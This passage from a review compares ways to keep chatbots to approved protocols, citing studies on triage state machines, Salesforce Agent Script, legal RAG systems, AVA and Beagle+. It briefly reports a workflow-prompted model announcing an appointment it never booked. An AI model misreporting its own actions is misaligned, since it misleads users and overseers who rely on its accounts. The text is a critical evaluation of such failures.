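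The version with state machines won at least two of the three votes on 34 of the 43 questions (79%). The nurses were unanimous on 23 questions and preferred it on 20 of those. They rated it highest for giving instructions that patients could act on, at 4.67 out of 5. It scored lower on efficiency, at 3.33 against 4.00 for the version with only the extra training. One nurse complained of a long exchange that ended with only a contact number. Another noticed that when a patient answered no to a question about a symptom, the chatbot sometimes just told them to contact the hospital, and the patient might wonder why they hadn't called in the first place. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the model pick out several facts from one message, so the software can skip questions the patient has already answered.

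The version with retrieval but no machines came last, with 1.67 out of 5 for accuracy. This matters for the full system too, because it uses retrieval for every message that its flows cannot handle.

These are expert ratings of written responses, and no patients were involved. The nurses did not know which version they were reading, but they may have guessed, because the state machines' responses were noticeably longer and had several turns. They rated how appropriate each response was, and nobody counted omissions or departures. All three versions had a general prompt telling the model to do things like empathize and ask follow-up questions, but only the state machines had the nurses' decision trees. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of having the trees from the benefit of having software enforce them. Separating the two would require another version with the same trees written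 in its prompt.

### The same procedure in a prompt and in software

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) at Observe.AI, a company that supplies AI agents to call centers, made this comparison for customer service. Their paper, *Beyond IVR*, introduces JourneyBench, a test of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. Each procedure is a graph without loops. Each node is a task, such as assessing the risk of a loan, with its own instructions, tools and conditions for moving on. For example, the risk tool can return "acceptable" or "high", and each result leads to a different node. A language model drafted ten graphs, five call-center workers checked each one, and three of the four that passed every check went into the test.

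The researchers built two kinds of agent. One had the entire procedure in its system prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. The other received only the instructions and tools for the current node, while software chose the next node based on the result of each tool call.

The scoring is strict about order. If the agent makes exactly the expected tool calls in the expected sequence, its score for the conversation is

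Σᵢ Cᵢ / Σᵢ Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the number of values that call i needs and Cᵢ is the number the agent got right. Otherwise the score is 0. An agent that makes three correct calls but gets one of five values wrong scores 0.8. An agent that approves a loan without the risk assessment scores 0, even if the applicant would have passed. This catches the skipped steps that a comparison of final databases misses, at least when the step involves a tool. An agent that never reads out a required warning loses nothing, though, and one that sensibly retries a failed call would presumably score 0 for the extra call.

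The table gives average scores for two of the four models.

| Situation | GPT-4o, prompt | GPT-4o, software | GPT-4o-mini, prompt | GPT-4o-mini, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Average of the three domains | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

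The dialogue manager helped these two models only in conversations where something went wrong, and made no difference in the rest. With only a prompt, the models often carried on after a failed call or without information they needed, whereas the dialogue manager made them stop. The smaller model with the dialogue manager did better overall than the larger one with only a prompt.

All the models are from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with a failed tool, so the gap has probably narrowed. Some of the gap may also be due to shorter prompts, since the agents guided by software saw one task at a time and had much less to misread. Even when the software picks the right step, the model may carry it out incorrectly. In one case an agent submitted a credit score of 700, an example value from the tool's description, when the customer had said 720. Balaji and colleagues report that their company's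 dialogue managers handle more than 6,000 calls a day, but that figure doesn't measure how closely they follow the protocol.

### Salesforce's Agent Script

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has made a similar change to Agentforce, its product for building agents. Most of the public information about this change comes from Salesforce itself. In the earlier version, the model chose each action from the user's latest message. Salesforce tells software architects that these agents took different routes through the same workflow, returned to steps the user had already completed, and could not give regulated companies a reliable record of the process. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model.

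The new version, in general release since February 2026, uses a language called Agent Script. Developers write fixed logic and prompts in the same file, and a state machine runs the result, calling the model only when it reaches a prompt. Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer. The script collects the two account numbers and the amount, compares the amount with the transfer limit, and fetches the balance. A variable that starts as false becomes true only when every check has succeeded. Until then, the transfer tool is absent from the model's list of tools, so the model cannot call it even if the customer insists. When the tool does appear, the software fills in the accounts and the amount from values it stored earlier. If those values are right, this should prevent mistakes like the 700 credit score at that step.

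The gates need careful programming. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate, since that would bring back the uncertainty the gate is meant to remove. A gate that stays open after an action can lead the model to repeat the action indefinitely. The setting that shows a result to the user immediately also makes the platform skip any checks the developer placed after the model's reply.

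Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* gives further reasons from the company's own use of agents. An agent that quizzed its sales staff on new products sometimes fixated on technical details that no seller needed. A customer-service agent recommended competitors' software, so the company imposed a rule against mentioning any other company's products. The agent then could not help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company dropped the rule and went back to prompting, instructing the agent to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. A hard rule suits a question that software can answer exactly, such as whether the balance covers the transfer, but whether mentioning a competitor is helpful depends on the conversation.

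News reports described the change as a sign that Salesforce was losing trust in language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, disputed this in an interview with Morgan (*Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*). But he said that models reason less consistently as workflows grow more complex, and that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. None of these accounts gives error rates from before and after the change. They are decent evidence of the problems a large vendor ran into, but they do little to show that Agent Script solves them.

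### When the next step depends on a person's words

In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can interpret symptoms that patients describe in their own words. Their system helps people decide whether they need a doctor. It uses 100 flowcharts adapted from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011.

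The system picks a flowchart from the person's age, sex and first description of the problem. After each question, a model fills in four fields about the reply: whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the person sounds uncertain. The software moves on only after a clear yes or no. Otherwise it repeats the question or asks the person to confirm, which is better than leaving the protocol when a reply is ambiguous.

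In a test with 2,000 opening descriptions, the correct flowchart was among the top three search results 95.29% of the time. But the system can follow only one chart at a time, and it chose the right one in 84.66% of cases. Many errors involved symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Liu and colleagues suggest showing people the top three charts as well, though a person with both symptoms may not know which chart to choose either.

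The other headline figure is 99.10% accuracy in following a flowchart, measured on 37,200 replies. This counts the system as correct whenever it stays at the same step after an uncertain reply. When replies were vague but leaned towards yes or no, the system correctly read only about 23% of them as a clear yes or no. Nearly all the rest would have led to another question, which is a safe way to fail but makes the conversation longer for the user.

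The researchers also scored each reply separately and assumed that the system was already on the right chart. If a chart takes five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of choosing the right chart and following it without error is roughly 0.8466 × 0.991⁵, or about 81%. Nobody has tested whole conversations to check this estimate.

Language models wrote all the descriptions and replies, with no patients involved. The descriptions were based on the flowcharts' own text, which may make them easier to match than what a worried person would type. Accuracy in choosing a chart ranged from 79.6% to 90.6% depending on which model wrote the descriptions, and was lower for the two models whose descriptions were more generic. The system cannot detect that it is on the wrong chart, so a person could answer every question accurately and still get the wrong advice.

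CLARITY, the Russian chatbot, asks about symptoms and suggests which specialist to see. It held 55,856 conversations in a two-month pilot on a national telehealth platform. Its state machine has a state for emergencies, which triggers a prepared procedure such as telling the user to call an ambulance. A classifier decides when to enter this state, and in a test on 682 conversations it detected only 49% of the emergencies.

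Shaposhnikov and colleagues explain that the classifier's high miss rate was partly a choice. Every alert goes to an on-call doctor, so the hospital wanted false alarms in no more than 2% of ordinary conversations. The researchers estimate that about 7% of conversations are true emergencies. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would include 70 emergencies, and the classifier would miss about 36 of them. The software follows its emergency protocol every time it enters the emergency state, but it never enters that state for about half of the people who need it. As a backstop, the platform shows every user a fixed questionnaire about warning signs, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

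CLARITY can also omit questions, because another classifier decides when it has asked enough to suggest a specialist. In an earlier pilot of 1,534 consultations, the average consultation took two minutes and 13 seconds, and 31% of users said that CLARITY asked too few questions. The developers had not yet established why, but they planned to investigate whether the classifier ended the questions too early, among other possible causes. A finite-state machine guarantees that required questions come first only if it has a state for each of them, and CLARITY had one state for all the questioning.

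### Fixed questions in legal interviews

Legal-aid organizations used dialogue managers long before language models. In a guided interview, a program asks fixed questions, skips those that earlier answers make irrelevant, and fills in a court form. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) reports that LawHelp Interactive, an American service of this kind, has produced more than a million sets of documents in each of the last several years. These programs produce reliable forms but give people little help with questions that need a long answer in their own words.

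People seeking free legal help with a housing problem may wait on hold for hours, only to learn that they don't qualify. Missouri Tenant Help uses ordinary code and a language model to screen them. According to Stanford Law School, the site first asks fixed questions on matters such as citizenship, income and location, and the code applies the formal rules. The tenant then explains the problem in their own words, and the model compares this explanation with the local program's written criteria. It replies that the tenant probably qualifies, that they don't, or that more information is needed, and it can ask up to ten follow-up questions. The developers gave the model the local criteria as text because they change too often to keep turning them into code.

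Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, tested the first responses of eight models in 48 cases, made by applying the rules of three programs to 16 invented scenarios. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, was right in 39 cases and had an F1 score, which combines missed cases with false ones, of 0.82 out of 1. Of its nine apparent errors, two were mistakes in the human answers and one came from an ambiguous rule. Across all 384 responses, the models wrongly turned an applicant away only three times, but asked needless questions 83 times and wrongly accepted an applicant 49 times. This balance of errors suits a tool that advises people before they speak to staff, because staff can correct a wrong acceptance but never hear from someone who has given up.

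The follow-up questions were weaker. The researchers simulated 11 conversations with tenants who revealed information a little at a time, and a legal-aid attorney reviewed the transcripts. The attorney considered the outcome correct in 73% of the conversations but found that the model missed useful questions in 63%. The attorney still gave the tool full marks for overall satisfaction, so even an expert's general rating may be a poor measure of omissions. The sample is tiny, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

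Newer models have not entirely fixed this. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (2026), Steenhuis and Harvey studied FETCH, a tool that matches people with lawyers for the Oregon State Bar. Bar staff complained that it used legal jargon and asked for information applicants had already given. Rewriting the prompts did not help enough, but switching to GPT-5, a stronger and more expensive model, did. Even then, the questions brought out the relevant facts less reliably in some areas of law, including domestic violence.

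In one test case, a person asks for advice on separating from a partner. The partner has cut off the person's access to the bank account, which changes the case because it can be a form of domestic violence. A model might not ask about this because nothing in the opening message points to it. Screening protocols in family law have staff routinely ask about safety, and Steenhuis and Harvey recommend adding fixed sets of questions for such areas. CLARITY likewise backs up its emergency classifier with a questionnaire.

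The model should not reproduce fixed wording either. Lauritsen and Westermann propose adding a chat to LawHelp Interactive's questionnaire for domestic violence orders in Washington State, at the point where applicants must describe in writing what happened. To test whether a model could do such work, they gave GPT-4o 15 flawed documents and had it ask for the missing facts and write corrected versions. All five letters to a landlord and four of five sales contracts met the requirements, but only one of five employment contracts did, and these were the documents with a prescribed template. The model had asked for every missing fact in those cases and invented none, so the problem was reproducing the template's text. Document software has filled in templates correctly for decades, so the model could collect the facts and leave the contract to the software. Lauritsen and Westermann also warn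 that critics may attack a chat that helps people write court statements as unauthorized legal practice or witness coaching.

### Phases of a therapy

Therapy is harder to divide into states, since its steps often end with a change in how the patient feels. *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity* (Devilee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for cognitive behavioural therapy. Its example is Competitive Memory Training, a seven-phase treatment for low self-esteem. Early on, the patient identifies negative beliefs about themselves. The model may ask about these beliefs and summarize them but must not challenge them. In the fifth phase, the patient practices holding on to a positive self-image in situations that make them insecure. The model may introduce such situations only if the patient meets certain criteria, and it must stop if the distress escalates.

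The design has four levels of control, which govern

- the overall role of the system, including what it must never do;
- the actions open to the model in the current phase;
- the criteria for moving to the next phase;
- the log of decisions, which lets a clinician check fidelity afterwards.

This position paper presents no working system or trial. Its idea has some appeal because models in exposure therapy comforted patients who were supposed to stay with their distress. A dialogue manager could at least inform the model of the current phase and what that phase rules out. But the model would receive this information as a prompt and could still offer the forbidden comfort unless something else checked its replies.

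The criteria for moving on are a bigger difficulty. Software can confirm that a balance covers a transfer, but someone has to judge whether a patient's positive self-image is strong enough for them to face a difficult situation. Devilee and colleagues do not specify how to judge this. A patient's own rating would be easy to put into a rule but might be wrong, and using a model's judgement would give the key decision back to the model, which the design was meant to prevent. They do consider other objections, such as that adolescents may dislike a system that feels too directive.

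### Letting the model leave a flow and return

Strict dialogue managers bring back some of the rigidity of scripted chatbots. But *FlowAgent* (2025) points out that a model given a workflow in its prompt can announce an appointment it never booked. Several designs therefore aim for a middle ground between strict control and prompting.

When a user asks a question that the script does not cover, a classifier moves CLARITY into a state called free dialogue, where the model answers under a system prompt that keeps it to medical topics. The script still determines the rest of the consultation. This state is easy to add to a strict state machine and probably removes much of the frustration, but during free dialogue the operator controls the model through little more than the prompt. *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (2025) instead gives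 each state its own prompt, so the model can converse freely within a step while following that step's rules, such as a length limit for phone screens.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a second model as a guide, which updates a list of the user's open requests at every turn. For each request, the guide goes through the procedure node by node, quotes each node's completion criterion, cites the evidence from the conversation, and stops at the first node that the conversation has not satisfied. Software stores the result. The catheter patient with no fever but pus around the tube would have two open requests, and the chatbot could deal with one and come back to the other.

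The drawback of a guide model is that a model now judges whether each step is complete. A reviewer can read the graph but cannot know in advance how the model will apply it, whereas in the catheter chatbot a reviewer can read all 72 conditional transitions before any patient uses them. The quoted evidence does make the guide's mistakes easier to find afterwards. The guide also adds a long model call to every turn.

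A strict machine is better for short procedures where a wrong step is dangerous, and a looser one is better where people often raise several problems at once. An operator can also combine the two in one conversation. For example, the guide could track the fever and the pus in whatever order the patient mentions them, while ordinary code compares the temperature with 38°C.

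## Answers drawn from approved documents

A dialogue manager can control when the model explains a court form, but the explanation still comes from what the model learned in training, which may be out of date or about the wrong state. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of approved documents and puts the best matches in the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them. This appeals to courts, legal charities and hospitals because they already have the documents, and someone has usually reviewed them. But the approved text is only part of the prompt, and the model can still generate something that isn't in it.

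### How the search works

Before anyone uses the chatbot, software splits the approved documents into passages. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a test of legal retrieval systems, splits a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens each. A short passage can separate a rule from its exception, while a long one is harder to match to a question because it mixes several topics.

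An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the replies, then turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. Its training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the software compares q with the vector d of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

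cos(q, d) = Σᵢ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σᵢ qᵢ² × √Σᵢ dᵢ²)

This value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the formula divides by the lengths of the vectors, only their directions affect the result.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which have no obvious meaning individually. Suppose instead that a vector has only three, which measure how much a text concerns vehicles, death and paperwork. Someone asks a probate chatbot, "How do I get my late mother's car put in my name?", and the question's vector is (2, 2, 1).

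| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring a vehicle title after the owner dies | (2, 1, 2) | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Who inherits when there is no will | (0, 3, 0) | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| How to pay a filing fee | (0, 0, 3) | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |

For the top passage, the sum is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8, and both vectors have length 3. If the software keeps the best two passages, the model receives the question, the passages on titles and inheritance, and an instruction to cite the passage that supports each statement. The user can then follow the link to check the statement.

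Similarity is only a substitute for relevance, though. If the passage on fees also said that a title transfer requires payment in advance, the model in this example would never receive that requirement.

### Which part failed

An answer can go wrong because the search missed the right passage, because the model misread a passage it had, or because the model added something from its training. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions, each based on one passage, and used three yes-or-no checks to tell these failures apart. They recorded whether the answer was correct (c), whether the retrieved passages supported it (g, for grounded), and whether the search had found the intended passage (r). This gives three types of error:

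- a hallucination, if g = 0;
- a retrieval error, if g = 1, c = 0 and r = 0;
- a reasoning error, if g = 1, c = 0 and r = 1.

An unsupported answer counts as a hallucination even if it is correct, because a lawyer cannot verify it from the sources.

One study tested three embedding models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The best embedding model, Kanon 2, found the intended passage for 86% of questions, while the other two found it for 52% and 53%. Answers were correct 94% of the time with Kanon 2, compared with 76.5% and 74% with the others. Switching between the language models changed the share of correct answers by only 1.6 points on average.

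Poor search also led the language model to invent more answers. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best embedding model and 82% with the worst. An operator who saw only the invented answers might replace the language model, when improving the search would be the better fix.

The size of the effect is less certain. The Butlers' company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2. They also worded the questions as differently as they could from the passages, which may lower a weak embedding model's score more than everyday questions would. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, although the Butlers' own review put its grading accuracy at 99%.

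### When the search misses

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts follow 200 questions through each stage of a typical medical retrieval system. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of a medical licensing exam. The team listed the facts an adequate answer to each question needed. Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages contained any of these facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. When a person asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B included material from them in its reply.

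Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The experts rated 62.0% of GPT-4o's responses as factual with retrieval, down from 68.0% without it. Omissions also increased. When the search found no support for a needed fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. A model that receives the wrong passages may leave out information it would otherwise have given the patient.

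The team then tested two remedies together. In the first, a model reasons about what the question requires, and the software searches with that reasoning instead of the user's own words. The second is a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, that removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. On medical exam questions, the combination beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. It can still fail, because the search depends on the model's first guess. In one child's case that guess was parvovirus, so the search never found the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

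Stronger models gained less from retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower on the exam questions with ordinary retrieval than it did unaided. With the improved version it scored 1.0 point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that such models already contain most of the information in public medical references, so the passages add little and sometimes mislead.

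This argument against retrieval is weaker for protocols than it may seem, because no model can learn a hospital's unpublished procedure from public text, and an operator may want answers to match the approved version even when the model could give another respectable one. But having local documents doesn't guarantee good results. Retrieval without state machines came last in the nurses' ratings of the catheter chatbot. Kim and colleagues advise operators to compare each system with the same model without retrieval, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model, the search or the documents change. Few of the projects described here have published such a comparison.

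### When the model misreads what it has

A model can find a relevant document and still use it incorrectly. In work by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o told a questioner that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. Such a citation can do harm by making an unsupported claim look checked. More than half of the retrieved passages the two models cited were irrelevant to the question.

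False assumptions in a question cause similar trouble. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of a question about how the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but a search will find plenty of passages about assessments, and many systems accepted the premise and answered as if it were true.

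One study tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on questions about the GDPR and a national civil code in French. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest share of answers containing an unsupported claim, at 20.1% on the GDPR and 8.3% on the civil code. The worst systems, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached 48.3% and 45.8%. Most of the faulty answers had only one unsupported claim. Long answers contribute to the high rates. GPT-5's answers on the GDPR averaged about 18 claims each, so an error rate of only 1.5% per claim was enough to put an unsupported claim in a fifth of them.

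Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. On the GDPR, all six did worse on false-premise questions than on general ones. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the rate of faulty answers rose from 15.6% to 30.8%. The results only partly support their conclusion that the new questions confirm their earlier findings. On the civil code, the same GPT-5 system's rate rose from 8.3% on the earlier questions to 33.8% on the new ones, and its rank fell from best to tied for second worst. For several systems, a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, is also higher than the looser count, though it should be lower. The percentages are therefore rough, and a good score on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict a good score on another.

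All four language models are now old. Their results are not obviously better than those of the first commercial legal tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) was the first study to test such tools, and *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for them. The questions and scoring differed, so the comparison doesn't measure progress.

To reduce misreading, developers can tell the model to check the assumptions in a question before answering it, use a stronger model, or ask for shorter answers, which contain fewer claims to get wrong. They can also use a separate program to compare each claim with the passage it cites. Sometimes the approved page is unclear, and the best remedy is to rewrite it.

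### When the documents have no answer

Models are most likely to fill in from training when the documents don't contain the answer. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* describes a ChatGPT system that answered patients' questions during consultations about consent to treatment. Doctors found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers from ordinary ChatGPT and in 5 of 52 answers from a version that could retrieve information from a document of frequently asked questions. In four of those five cases, the document did not contain the answer.

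When the approved documents don't answer a question, the natural remedy is to decline. Software can do this without relying on the model by requiring a minimum similarity score between the question and a passage. If no passage reaches the minimum, the software shows the user a fixed message and a phone number without running the model. A high minimum will turn away people whose questions the documents do answer, especially if they use unusual words, so developers have to choose it by testing.

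A minimum score also misses questions that the documents cover in topic but don't answer. Someone might ask how long it takes to transfer a car title. The passage on titles would score well even if it didn't include the time. A developer can therefore have a model judge whether the passages are sufficient before it writes an answer. *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Personalized Breast Cancer Treatment Plans* (2025) describes a prototype with such a step, which triggers another round of work if the material is insufficient. The model's judgment can be wrong too, but this check tests whether the passages answer the question, not just whether they match its topic.

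### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant shows how much work it takes to keep a chatbot to its documents. Alaska's court system already ran a family law helpline, where staff explain procedures for free, and wanted a low-cost equivalent for probate. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports American courts, provided a grant, and the legal technology company LawDroid built the chatbot. A consultant at the center told NBC News that it "was supposed to be a three-month project", but by the start of 2026 it had taken well over a year and three months.

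The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that the team put much of its effort into the documents, turning the court's own information into pairs of questions and answers and putting every reference and response through legal review. The model still composed its own replies, unlike systems that can only choose whole approved sentences, and AVA still invented things. The nonexistent law school, for example, clearly came from outside the documents, since no court page could have supplied it. The consultant said that hallucinations occurred whichever model the team used.

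To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions on probate, such as which form to use for a dead relative's car. Staff put each one to the chatbot, recorded the reply and judged it for accuracy and clarity. This took too long to repeat after every change, so they cut the list to 15 questions according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026), or 16 according to NBC News. The shorter list includes questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and common basic ones.

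That is a sensible way to catch old mistakes coming back, but it can't establish that AVA is reliable. A chatbot that gave wrong answers 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 15 independent questions right. With 91 questions, a chatbot with an error rate of just over 3% would have the same chance of getting them all right. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had said that a project like this needed to be 100% accurate, because people who act on a wrong or incomplete answer could suffer real harm.

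The court scaled back its goal for AVA before launching it in January 2026. Marz told NBC News that the court had wanted to match what human staff can share, but was not confident that chatbots could do so because of "some inaccuracies and some incompleteness". A strict rule against outside information does not prevent incomplete answers, such as one that leaves out a deadline.

Users of the Alaska Court System's chatbot, AVA, now have to read and agree to some information before their first question. The court keeps transcripts to improve the chatbot and says it may have outside organizations audit the answers and publish a report. Its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions* also promises that AVA provides information only from the court's webpages. AVA is designed to do this, but the law school error is a reason to doubt that any retrieval system can guarantee it. It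 is safer to rely on the same page's advice to check every answer against the linked court pages.

### British Columbia's Beagle+

Beagle+ answers questions about everyday legal problems in British Columbia using the websites of the People's Law School, a nonprofit that explains the law to the public. Volunteer lawyers review the content. The system prompt instructs the model to use that content and to say when none of it is relevant.

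People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes a test using 42 difficult questions from real people. The websites had no answer to 17 of them, so the set also tested how the chatbot responded when its documents lacked an answer. Three lawyers rated each reply for safety, meaning legal accuracy on points that affect a person's rights or next steps, and for value to the user. The organization published the questions and answers. The table shows four of the seven versions it tested in the fall of 2023.

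| Version | Safe replies (of 42) | Very valuable replies (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first prompt | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third prompt | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third prompt | 41 | 25 |

Safety was already near its maximum by late October, when almost none of the replies were very valuable. Replies later became more valuable, first with a prompt that asked for links and simpler language, then with a newer model. On this small set, the chatbot became more useful with little change in safety.

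People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 70% in April 2023 to 99% in February 2024, when the chatbot opened to the public. Staff lawyers then reviewed every conversation in the first year and judged 99% of them legally accurate. They fixed about half of the remaining 1% by editing the websites and the rest by changing the prompt. For example, the chatbot now asks which level of court is involved if the user hasn't made it clear.

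These are the best published results for a legal chatbot of this kind, but the organization evaluated its own product and doesn't define accuracy. It reports 80% accuracy for October 2023, but its test data includes a version from that month with 41 of 42 replies rated safe, so the two measures must differ. The 99% figure also comes from GPT-4-era models. Beagle+ now runs on GPT-5.4, which is probably better but would need its own review.

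It is hard to say whether Beagle+ did better than AVA, because the two had different documents and standards, and AVA has no comparable published figure. They differ more clearly in how much their teams checked, since the Beagle+ team read every conversation and the AVA team found 91 test questions too many.

Retrieval can also cover much more than one area of law. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested a service that answers questions using only Canadian government websites. The office measured the service's accuracy at 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials. The last trial had 3,222 questions, and about one answer in 30 was wrong.

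### Chatbots for cancer guidelines

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers, publishes treatment guidelines that many oncologists follow. These guidelines suit retrieval well because they are long, they change often, and a doctor needs to know which page a recommendation came from.

Researchers have built several prototypes on these guidelines, including the breast cancer system with the sufficiency check. Its developers counted departures (treatments that were not in the guidelines or contradicted them) separately from omissions (relevant treatments that the system left out). This was a good choice, because a single accuracy figure would have mixed the two.

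Another prototype gave the guideline text to Claude 2, a model from 2023. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of studies on cancer treatment decisions, reports that the prototype reached 89% accuracy, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone and 78% for GPT-4. Only the three-point difference between the two Claude 2 results can show the effect of the guidelines, because GPT-4 is a different model, though the review treats the result as a substantial gain.

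These prototypes came before the NCCN's own chat tool of December 2026 and are not evidence that it works. An evaluation of that tool should use realistic patient cases, include some that the guidelines do not settle, and count missing treatments as well as wrong ones. It should also test the same model on the same cases without the guidelines.

### Approved sources in the wrong order

Retrieval ranks passages by how well they match the latest question, without regard to which step of a protocol comes next. Suppose a court wants its chatbot to find out whether there is a will before it discusses any forms. If a user opens by asking for a form, retrieval will return passages about forms. The reply could be accurate and properly cited but still skip the required question about the will.

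Developers can write "ask about the will first" into the documents or the system prompt, but then the order depends on the model following an instruction, whereas a dialogue manager can enforce it. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, is building a portal where people who go to court without a lawyer can follow a step-by-step path with buttons or ask an AI assistant that uses the same court-provided content (Frank, 2026, *A Summer of Site Visits*). The buttons fix the order of the steps, which the shared content cannot do by itself. The catheter chatbot combined both approaches in one conversation.

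### Keeping the documents current

When a rule changes, someone has to edit the approved page, and the software has to split it again, compute new vectors and delete the old passages. If both versions stay in the store, they will be almost equally similar to any question on the subject, and the model may answer from either. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that the developers of AVA and Beagle+ warned courts that conflicting information across pages often confuses models.

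Beagle+ uses a program that scans the legal websites every night and passes any changes to the chatbot. This keeps the answers current, but a mistake on a website reaches the chatbot by the next morning. AVA's reviewed pairs protect against that, but they require more manual work because a lawyer has to find every answer that a new rule affects. A mixed approach would update automatically but hold changes to deadlines, fees and eligibility until a lawyer approves them.

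An update can also break answers that nobody meant to change, for example by pushing a good passage out of the top few results. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review on liver disease, says that guideline systems need to be evaluated for version control and for performance after updates. After each change, operators can rerun a fixed set of questions and add some whose answers have just changed. They should also store the version of each passage with the transcript, so they can later check what the approved document said at the time.

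Computing costs far less than staff time. AVA's developer said 20 questions cost about 11 cents in one setup, and OpenAI charged at most $75 a month for Beagle+. Runyon advises setting aside at least 30% of one person's time for working on the documents and reviewing answers, and another 30% of someone's time for the technical work. Some of this work continues after launch even if the law doesn't change, because companies retire old models. AVA's developer expects to need regular checks and new prompts when that happens.

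## Models trained to choose among approved sentences

Retrieval gives a model approved text to work from, but the model still writes the reply. In a stricter method, the model only chooses from a catalogue of approved sentences. The operator prepares the catalogue, leaving blanks for details such as a name or an amount. At each turn the model picks one or more entries by number. Ordinary software then looks up the sentences, fills in the blanks from the company's records, and sends or speaks the result.

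A model restricted this way cannot invent a refund rule or a law school, because the catalogue contains no such sentence. A lawyer can also read the whole catalogue before launch. But the model can still leave out a required sentence, or pick a good one at the wrong moment. Tessa made the second mistake when it praised a user who had just described hating their appearance. The details filled into a sentence's blanks can also be wrong if the records they come from are wrong.

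### How hard the choice is

A system can sometimes use fixed rules instead of a model to choose among approved messages. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a service whose developers drafted message templates with language models and then revised them with clinicians. The rules trigger each message when, for example, a patient misses a measurement or reports an abnormal blood pressure.

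Rules like these can handle numbers, but not a debtor's explanation over the phone of why they can't pay. In *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked with China Merchants Bank to build a catalogue of more than 1,000 sentences for such calls. A large model drafted the sentences from recordings of human collectors, and experts reviewed them. During a call, a search program shortlists sentences, a language model scores each one for empathy, problem-solving and relevance, and the system uses the one with the highest score.

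To test the scoring, seven debt-collection experts each chose the best of three shortlisted replies in 52 situations. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). The best model, Qwen2-72B, matched their most popular choice 73% of the time but was too slow for live calls. A smaller model trained on Qwen2-72B's scores matched the experts' top choice 58% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the mismatches were probably acceptable replies, since the experts often disagreed.

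The bank also tried the new sentences in about 600,000 calls over a month, and the share of debt it recovered rose by 0.5%. It kept its old chatbot workflow for this test, so the result is evidence for the sentences but not for the method of choosing them. Expert approval also depends on the experts' standards, and the nine persuasion strategies in the catalogue include "Pressure Through Family".

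### The legal order of a debt-collection call

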